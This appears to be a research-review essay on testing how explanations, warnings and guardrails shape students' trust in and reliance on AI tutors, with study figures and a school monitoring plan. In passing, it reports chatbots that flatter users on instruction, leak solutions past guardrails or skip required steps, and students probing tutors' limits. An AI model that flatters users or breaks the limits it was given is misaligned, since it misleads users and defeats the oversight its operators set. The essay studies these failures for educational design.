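Take a chatbot tutor for beginner programmers. The school assigns students by chance to one of four groups. One group gets no text, and each of the others reads one of these:

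- Purpose: "This tutor helps you learn to write your own programs. Don't use it to write code that you hand in."
- Process: "This tutor is a language model. It builds each answer from patterns in text, and it doesn't run your code."
- Performance: "In our tests, 80 of 100 answers were right. Most of the mistakes were about loops."

Separate groups are necessary because testing only a combined text, like Orgill and colleagues' statement about an AI grader, can't show which part worked. A school that plans to publish a combined text can add a fifth group for it. It could also give another group an equally long, irrelevant text, such as instructions for changing the font, since even an empty explanation seemed to raise acceptance in Ooge and colleagues' experiment.

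All students, including those who were not given a text, then take a short quiz. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that calibrated trust requires a reasonably accurate idea of what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. The quiz should cover all three, preferably with cases such as "The tutor says that this loop runs ten times. What could you do before relying on that?"

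Asking students whether they understood the explanation can't replace quizzing them on it. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's trust ratings by 0.255 points. Nearly all of that increase, 0.239 points, went along with a rise in how well people felt they understood the AI. If feeling that they understand raises people's trust, a fluent but wrong explanation might raise it just as much. The school should also keep the results of students who fail the quiz. Dropping them would make the groups no longer comparable, because students who read carefully probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

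To measure trust, the school can use a published questionnaire and add one question: "Of the tutor's next 100 answers, how many do you think will be right?" The school can compare this guess with the tutor's actual accuracy, which it can't do with a questionnaire score such as 5 out of 7. A student who guesses 95 when the true figure is 80 trusts the tutor too much.

To measure reliance, the school shows students 20 stored answers from the tutor, 16 right and 4 wrong, and asks them to accept, check or reject each one. With stored answers, the school knows in advance which are wrong, and every group sees the same ones. Checking a doubtful answer is often the best choice, so the school should record checking separately, along with what the student decides afterwards. At the end, the school should tell students which answers were wrong so that they don't leave believing them.

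The wrong answers determine how many students the test needs. Suppose students without a text accept half of the wrong answers, and the school wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The school needs about 385 judgments of wrong answers in each group, or 97 students judging four each. In practice it needs more students, perhaps 150 in each group, because a student who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next.

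A few weeks later, the school should repeat the quiz, the trust questions and the task with new stored answers. Most studies, including Kizilcec's, stop on the first day. By the fourth week, students have seen the tutor make mistakes and may have forgotten the text, so a difference between the groups may have disappeared or reversed.

### Purpose against process in three videos

No study has run this whole procedure in a school. The closest test of a purpose message against a process message comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. All three had similar introductions and conclusions and a passage on learning from data, but the main part differed:

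- The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, using clues in the text and probabilities.
- The tool video listed tasks that language models are good for, such as summarizing texts and practicing for interviews, and gave tips on wording requests.
- The companion video presented language models as social partners that understand and care about the user.

The machine video is a process explanation and the tool video is roughly a purpose explanation, though of language models in general rather than one product.

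In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 American adults who knew little about AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated their trust in the outputs of language models from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, a reliable difference. The averages for the machine video and for no video fell in between.

Presenting a language model as a tool produced more trust than presenting it as a friend, but that result doesn't help a school decide whether to explain the model's purpose or give no explanation. The relevant comparison is between the tool video and no video. That difference was less than half a point, and the experiment doesn't establish that the tool video raised trust at all.

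The tool video did raise people's confidence that they could get language models to do what they wanted, to 5.39, compared with 4.70 without a video. This is slightly worrying because the video didn't teach viewers when to doubt the model. Its script contains no excluded uses, error rates or advice on checking an answer, and it recommends rewording the request or asking again if the output is unsatisfactory. The experiment didn't test a purpose statement that lists excluded uses and known errors.

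People who had watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of what language models can think and feel (4.95, against 4.47 for those who had watched none), although the videos described language models very differently. This is another reason to test comprehension with a quiz.

The second experiment, in August 2025, measured reliance in 604 other adults. They answered eight hard factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contained a contradiction. One, for example, said at first that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later that diving there was banned.

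The purpose message hardly changed reliance. People chose the same option as Theta 74.42% of the time after the tool video, 75.10% after the machine video, 76.58% after the companion video and 75.83% without a video. The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.49).

The machine video did change how people treated contradictions. Averaged over all groups, people agreed with 85.15% of the consistent answers and 62.33% of the contradictory ones. Those who watched the machine video agreed with 87.26% and 57.05%, a significantly larger gap. Chen, Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine helps people stay vigilant. That seems plausible, since someone who has just learned that a model picks likely words one after another has less reason to assume that a contradiction makes sense.

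But this isn't yet evidence of less over-reliance. Half of the contradictory answers were right, so viewers who rejected more of them may have rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. The researchers didn't test whether the machine video changed agreement with wrong answers specifically, because they had chosen questions whose answers people weren't expected to know. A contradiction is probably a better warning sign in everyday use than it was in this experiment, so the same vigilance would do more good there.

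The questions also made it hard for any video to improve people's decisions. They came from an earlier study that had selected questions most people get wrong. People agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, so roughly 45% of their decisions were correct, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to schools. The participants weren't students and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Theta made far more mistakes than a decent tutor would, and people had no chance to become familiar with it. The study also measured trust and agreement in different people, nine months apart, so it can't show whether those who trusted language models more also relied on them more.

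Another result supports repeating the test after some use. Viewers of the tool video who rated the cognitive abilities of language models before answering Theta's questions gave an average rating of 5.33, and those who rated them afterwards gave 4.79. Answering just eight questions apparently lowered people's expectations.

### Supporting details and sources

The earlier study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), also introduced Theta. In it, 308 American adults received right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations were supporting details for the answer, like those a chatbot gives by default, and did not cover what the system is for or how it works.

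Kim and colleagues report agreement with right and wrong answers separately, so readers can calculate the share of correct decisions. Half of Theta's answers were right. The last column shows what the same acceptance rates would produce if 80% were right.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions, half right | Correct decisions, 80% right |
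|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the 100-output example. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a school would want. Without sources, adding an explanation also raised people's ratings of how well Theta justified its answer, from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the supporting details about equally convincing in both cases.

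The options rank differently in the last two columns. Sources alone produced the most correct decisions when half the answers were right, but an explanation alone would do slightly better if 80% were right, because catching errors matters less when there are fewer of them. The 80% result is only a calculation, and people would presumably behave differently with a better system and easier questions. Still, the change in ranking shows why a school should test an explanation with a realistic share of wrong outputs, or at least recalculate the result for that share.

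Only about 28% of people clicked on a source when the answer came with sources alone. Some of the benefit may come from people who read the sources, since 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the sources contradicted it. But others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but a tutor that attached invented ones might gain the same credibility.

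People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. The answers came from 2024 models, and current models probably contradict themselves less often, so students may get this warning less often.

### Lower trust, same reliance

Trust can also fall without any visible change in behavior. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit drafts that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. The researchers could ask a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, they used an ordinary interface that linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the sources. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which split the chatbot's answers and the papers into single claims, then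 marked unsupported claims in the answers and relevant claims from the papers that the chatbot had left out.

Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015). To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words people added, deleted or replaced, leaving out common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

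Someone who replaced 50 of 200 words would score 0.75, and someone who changed nothing would score 1. The average was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail. People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but left slightly more of its text unchanged, though the difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

Time pressure seems to be part of the reason. The researchers were supposed to finish each draft in about 20 minutes, the chatbot was slow, and more than half of them complained about the lack of time. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. They could doubt a draft quickly, but rewriting it would take most of the 20 minutes, a problem many instructors with a pile of essays will recognize.

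However, the measure may hide a change. A researcher who checked every claim and found the draft sound would get the same score, 1, as one who read nothing. If PaperTrail led people to correct errors they would otherwise have missed but also to leave good sentences alone, the average score might not change. With 26 people and widely varying scores, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. A school that asks teachers to edit AI-written feedback could avoid the problem with the measure by planting a few known errors in the drafts and counting how many the teachers miss.

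### Telling students that a tutor is an AI

Even the label "AI", a minimal explanation of a system, may affect how students see it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) told 27 computer science students that they would have one text-chat tutoring session with a human and one with an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both.

Students rated their connection with the tutor at a median of 19 out of 24 when they thought it was human and 16 when they thought it was an AI. They rated their own sense of competence at 10 out of 12 in both cases. Vu and colleagues compared four measures, so they required a p-value below 0.0125. None of the four differences met that threshold, including the difference in connection, which had a p-value of 0.038.

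The interviews make a difference in connection more believable. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could care about them or connect with them. But five felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, and some were more comfortable making mistakes or asking many questions when they thought nobody would judge them. The researchers didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the "human" sounded like an AI, which may have shrunk the differences. The researchers also didn't measure how readily students followed the tutor's hints.

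Earlier experiments with labels, reviewed by Vu and colleagues, had mixed results on trust. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that students considered the provider of feedback more trustworthy when it was labeled as AI, while Abendschein and colleagues found higher trust in a grader labeled as human. Nazaretsky and colleagues had students rate feedback before and after learning where it came from. Ratings of the AI's feedback fell after the disclosure, especially for how genuine it seemed. But Lipnevich and Smith found in 2009 that telling students a computer had written the feedback on their essays had little effect on their performance.

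Students might like a tutor less if they know it is an AI, but that doesn't justify concealing it. Every group in the test should know that the tutor is an AI before any of them reads a text. If students in the no-text group think a person is answering while the others read about "this AI tutor", the school will measure the effects of the disclosure and the explanation together.

### Why the results differ

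On average, explanations are associated with slightly higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than chatbots, and found a correlation of about 0.2. They call this moderate, but explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2² = 0.04). Results also varied widely between studies, and an estimated 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any one school.

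Explanations also improve people's decisions only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People with an AI system and explanations did better than people working alone, but only slightly better than people who saw the AI's output without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but Haag compared only explanations of particular outputs, such as which facts mattered most, and not explanations of the system's purpose.

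If explanations often make people accept more right and more wrong outputs, trust should rise slightly and the quality of decisions should change even less. With the acceptance rates from the 100-output example, explanations would increase trust in a system that was right two thirds of the time, but the number of correct decisions would stay the same.

The experiments on language models seem to differ mainly in what the information was about and how much work it took to act on it. The tool video was about language models in general and gave viewers no reason to doubt any particular answer, so it makes sense that agreement hardly changed. Sources came with each answer, and people could act on them by choosing the other of two options. PaperTrail also gave people specific reasons for doubt, but acting on them meant rewriting a draft under time pressure. The machine video was general too, but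 it may have made people take a visible contradiction in an answer more seriously.

This account was developed after the results were known and rests on a handful of very different experiments. The four-group test of the programming tutor could check it. If the account is right, the purpose text will have little effect on which answers students accept. The process text will help mainly with code that students can run themselves in a few seconds, because they can easily act on the warning that the tutor doesn't run code. The performance text will make students reject more wrong answers about loops, but it may also make them reject some right ones.

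## Preventing use outside the stated purpose

Telling students what an AI tutor is for may stop some of them from using it to write their homework, even if it hardly changes which answers they accept. Students can respect a limit without getting better at judging answers. But they have to notice the message, understand what it excludes, accept the limit, and still follow it when a deadline or a heavy workload makes the excluded use tempting.

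### From message to behavior

Suppose 100 students would otherwise have a course tutor write their graded code. The rates below are invented, and each applies only to the students who passed the step before:

| Step | Share who pass | Students left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 60% | 60 |
| Understand it | 80% | 48 |
| Accept it | 50% | 24 |
| Follow it under pressure | 50% | 12 |

At least half of the students who reach each step pass it, but the message changes the behavior of only 12 in 100 students (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12). If everyone who noticed the message understood it, the figure would rise to 15, and if everyone also noticed it, to 25. Any further increase depends on whether students agree with the limit and are able to keep to it.

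Even 25 is probably optimistic, because students who skip a message likely care less about it than those who read it. If only a quarter of the 40 who missed it would accept it, showing it to them would change 4 more students instead of 8.

An effect of this size is also hard to detect. If 15% of students normally ask for finished solutions, a message that stops 12% of them lowers the figure to 13.2%. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 5,900 students in each group, so a classroom experiment that finds no effect can't rule out one this small.

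The right remedy depends on where a person gets stuck:

- Someone who never saw the message needs it in a different place. A student who skipped the syllabus in September might read one line that appears when they paste in a graded exercise.
- An uninformed user has seen the message but doesn't know what it means in practice. A teacher who reads that a dropout score is "for supporting students" may think that honors placement counts as support. Naming the excluded use and giving the reason could fix this.
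- An unpersuaded user understands the message and disagrees with it, or doesn't care. Clearer wording won't help. The school has to block the use or make it less rewarding.
- Someone who accepts the message on Sunday and breaks it on Thursday night needs less pressure, such as an extension or a person to ask.

The message may also not appear. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied 900 conversations between users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college instructors had set up with written instructions. In 33.4% of the conversations, the chatbot didn't properly explain its role and what it could help with. A school that wants every student to see a purpose message should therefore make it a fixed part of the screen instead of relying on the model to deliver it.

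### Do warnings work?

Most experiments on warnings study over-reliance rather than off-purpose use, so they are indirect evidence about purpose messages. But a warning has to get through the same steps as a purpose message. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, similarly distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. In their review, general warnings about errors have the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising, although few studies have tested it.

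A typical general warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a test of it on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, read an argument for the other diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their diagnosis. They changed it 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The students followed the advice so rarely that the warning had little to reduce. The result is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because the cases were ambiguous, the experiment can't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

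Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did test that in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, presented at the CHI conference in 2025. They gave 400 people two hard questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and two pictures of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and answered again. One group saw only the advice. Another also read a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and a fourth saw reasons for an answer but not the answer itself.

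The table covers LSAT questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates.

| Advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions, half right | Correct decisions, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 61.6% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 68.0% |
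| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

The disclaimer made people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Highlighting and implied answers seemed to make people reject more of both, though the increase in rejected right advice could be due to chance. If 80% of the advice had been right, either of these two methods would have led to fewer correct decisions than leaving the advice unchanged.

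This is the best evidence for a simple disclaimer, but it is weak. The improvement in rejecting wrong advice was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the disclaimer didn't reliably improve how people used advice in the jar task. People also worked out their own answer first, which a student in a hurry may not do. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears with every answer.

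*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) compared a notice alone with a notice plus a small extra step. In a data science course, 129 students drafted a proposal and got eight suggestions from an AI, four sound and four flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited invented references. Every student saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. Half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

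With only the note, students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. When they also had to give reasons, they accepted 41% and 86%. The requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions without reducing acceptance of sound ones. The experiment had no group without the note, so it couldn't measure the note's own effect. The note may have helped a little, but it clearly left a lot of over-reliance.

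Many of the reasons were superficial. Students defended flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one with the same few words. Students who didn't simply accept everything also took longer when they gave reasons, with a median of about five minutes for eight suggestions instead of two. The extra time may be fine for one proposal, but students would probably start pasting in stock reasons if they had to give them every day.

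### Warnings people want to hear

Two larger studies seem to contradict each other. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat them as in the right. A banner that identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

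The gap between trust and influence is less certain than the title suggests. The two specific warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the smallest fall in trust. The researchers decided in advance that effects under 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the data are compatible with reductions in this belief of up to about 0.20. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had little effect on either trust or influence.

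By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning reduced a chatbot's influence on people's political views by 48%. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Without a warning, participants' views moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the chatbot's position. The warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate. It had no significant effect on trust in AI generally. The experiments didn't test whether warned people would also resist accurate advice.

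One possible explanation is that the political chatbot mostly argued against people's own views, so the warning gave them a reason to keep those views. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, and accepting the warning meant giving that up. This is a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, purpose messages are less likely to work on a student who wants a finished solution, because the chatbot is also giving that student what they want.

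### Feedback for people who can't tell

A warning doesn't show people which answers are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people didn't learn to distrust the consistently wrong assistant.

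The questions were so hard that people who answered them without help were right about 47% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge to check the assistant against, which is often true of students. Quick feedback probably helps an uninformed user more than another warning. A programming tutor could prompt students to run its code against a few tests right away, and a math tutor could have them substitute the answer back into the equation. Teachers can't get feedback on a dropout prediction for months or years, so they depend more on the error rates the school gives them.

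### Restricting instead of telling

A restriction can work on people who never noticed a message or don't agree with it. Its main weakness is that students can switch to another tool. Suppose a guardrail blocks 80 of the 100 students who want their code written, and 60% of those 80 turn to another chatbot. The other 32 change their behavior, compared with 12 who do so because of the message. The restriction does better than the message unless at least 85% of the blocked students leave. These numbers are also invented, and the share of students who leave is the hardest to determine.

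In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to one of four tutors, none of which was supposed to give complete solutions. Two gave brief, direct explanations and two answered only with questions. One tutor of each kind could see the problem and the student's code, while the other had to rely on what the student typed.

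The 132 students in the analysis rated how much their tutor had helped them complete the tasks. The tutor that asked questions and could see the code scored 3.53 out of 5, while the others scored between 4.12 and 4.27, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Perhaps students were especially irritated when a tutor that could see their mistake only asked questions. Its users were also the most likely to turn to another chatbot (23%, compared with 9% to 15% for the other tutors), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The 23% is 7 of 30 students, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

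Students who used another chatbot mostly complained about inadequate guidance, and a few said that the tutor went in circles. The 23% may leave out others, because Eastwood and colleagues excluded anyone who never used the assigned tutor, such as a student who went straight to ChatGPT.

The students disliked the stricter tutors, and the study gives no reason to think that frustration is a sign of learning. Of those with the lowest-rated tutor, 48% could fully explain a bug afterwards, compared with 67% of those whose tutor saw the code and gave direct explanations. That difference may be due to chance, and the test covered one task immediately after the exercise. The study also doesn't show whether guardrails work better than none, since all four tutors had them.

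### Restrictions that leak

Chatbots also have to follow the restrictions they are given. In the *EduWild* conversations, chatbots skipped steps their instructions required 53.8% of the time, over five times as often as they gave incorrect information. Liu and colleagues then gave ten chatbots extra instructions targeting six common failures, such as skipping steps or asking too many questions at once. In a randomized test with 200 college students, the average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. An AI model counted the failures, and the study did not measure what students learned. Still, it shows that rewriting a chatbot's instructions can make a restriction more reliable, which a school can try before it buys a different tutor.

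In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 142 student messages from an early version of PeteChat, a course tutor at Purdue University, before it had guardrails. Students directly sought answers in 7% of the messages and tested the system's limits in another 13.4%. The latter share rose to 22% when they were working on homework. The tutor sometimes gave them the solution. The researchers then designed a version that gives hints first, draws on course materials and lets instructors adjust its behavior.

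The messages came from only 31 conversations, so a few persistent students could account for much of the 22%. The paper explains why the designers chose these guardrails but reports no results for the redesigned version, so it can't show that they worked.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an approved tool can improve learning. The trial covered about 7,200 students in applied science, technology, engineering and math courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which a term later. The tools included practice tutors, simulations and coaches that asked questions. Most instructors set up the AI so that students had to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting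 an answer.

Scores on exams taken without AI, most of them proctored, rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis and 0.26 in the class-level analysis. A gain of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% range for the class-level figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the real benefit could be tiny or large. Engagement and satisfaction didn't detectably change.

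The trial didn't compare restricted tools with unrestricted ones, so it can't show how much the guardrails contributed. The guardrails also didn't always work. One instructor had rewritten a prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". The result does suggest that making the approved tool so helpful for the course that fewer students want another one would usefully complement restriction. Students valued extra practice and exam preparation most. They would have had less reason to value these if their exams had allowed AI, and the learning analysis left out classes with such exams.

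### Changing the incentives

A school can also keep the tool as it is and change what people gain by misusing it. Suppose a student who has AI write all their homework scores 95 on it instead of 70, but learns less and gets 60 on the exam instead of 70. If homework counts for 40% of the grade and the exam for the rest, the student gains 10 points from homework and loses 6 from the exam, so cheating raises the grade by 4 points. If homework counts for only 10%, cheating lowers the grade by 6.5 points. In this example, cheating raises the grade whenever homework counts for more than about 29% of it.

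Basing most of the grade on exams taken without AI works even on students who aren't persuaded by the tutor's stated purpose, because they still care about their grade. It also works whichever chatbot they use. But a December exam may not influence a student doing homework in October, so a short weekly quiz in class, also without AI, would probably do more. A drawback is that some students stop doing homework that barely counts.

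Incentives may reduce over-reliance too. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)*, access to incorrect AI advice lowered people's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, the loss was about 11 points, so the incentives removed only about a third of it. The study also wasn't about education.

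For staff, access rights and audits matter more than exams. If a teacher's account doesn't show dropout scores, the teacher can't consult them when choosing students for an honors class. Access should depend on the task as well as the job. For example, counselors might see the scores only during the weeks when they invite students to tutoring.

An audit checks some of the uses that access rights allow. If a school reviews a random 5% of lookups, someone who makes one improper lookup has a 5% chance of getting caught, but someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Audits therefore discourage repeated misuse more than a single improper lookup. Neither access rights nor audits restrain the people who control them, as Pasco County's agreement to share school data with the sheriff showed. None of the experiments above tested either measure, so the case for them rests on reasoning like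 this.

### Monitoring and deciding what to change

1. Before looking at any logs, write down what counts as off-purpose use and how much of it the school will tolerate. A limit of 10% of conversations may be reasonable for a tutor. For an AI-text detector, one misconduct case based only on a flag should be enough to trigger a review.

2. Tell users that staff will read a sample of conversations or lookups, and remove names where possible. Monitoring is itself a use of people's data, so it belongs in the school's record of approved uses.

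3. Check whether the system did its part. Read each conversation next to the instructions behind the chatbot, as Liu and colleagues did, to see whether the purpose message appeared and the guardrail held. If an AI model does the labeling, people should label some of the same conversations and compare.

4. Draw a random sample that includes deadline weeks. If 30 of 200 conversations are off-purpose, the rate is 15%, give or take 5 points. Sample each chatbot separately, since a few busy ones can hide problems in the rest. In *EduWild*, five of the 35 accounted for 56% of the conversations.

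5. Find out which step failed. A short anonymous survey can ask students whether they saw the message, whether they think the tutor may write graded code, and why they might ask it to.

6. Look for misuse that has moved. The same survey can ask about other chatbots, and exam results can show whether students are learning.

7. Change one thing, then repeat the sample at the same point in the next course.

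The findings suggest what to change:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Most people who misuse the system never saw the message | Move the message |
| They saw it but think the use is allowed | Reword it to name the use and give the reason |
| They know the use is excluded, and the school can block it without blocking the intended use | Restrict the system |
| They have moved to another tool | Improve the approved tool and change the assessment |
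| Serious harm continues after these changes, or hardly anyone uses the system for its purpose | Withdraw the system |

Suppose 15% of a tutor's conversations are requests for graded code, and 80% of the students surveyed know that this isn't allowed. Rewording the message could help at most the remaining 20%, so the instructor blocks the graded exercises instead and has the tutor offer a similar example. A term later, such requests make up 6% of conversations, but the share of students who report using another chatbot for graded code has risen from 20% to 35%. An instructor who looked only at the tutor's logs would think the restriction had worked. The instructor should keep the similar examples, which help students who still use the tutor, and move some homework credit to a weekly quiz.

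If a single misuse of a system can seriously harm someone, a school shouldn't wait a term to find out whether a change worked. If an instructor has opened a misconduct case because of a detector's flag alone, the school should drop the case and switch off the detector until the software requires other evidence to open a case. If people still open cases based on a flag alone after that, the school should withdraw the detector.
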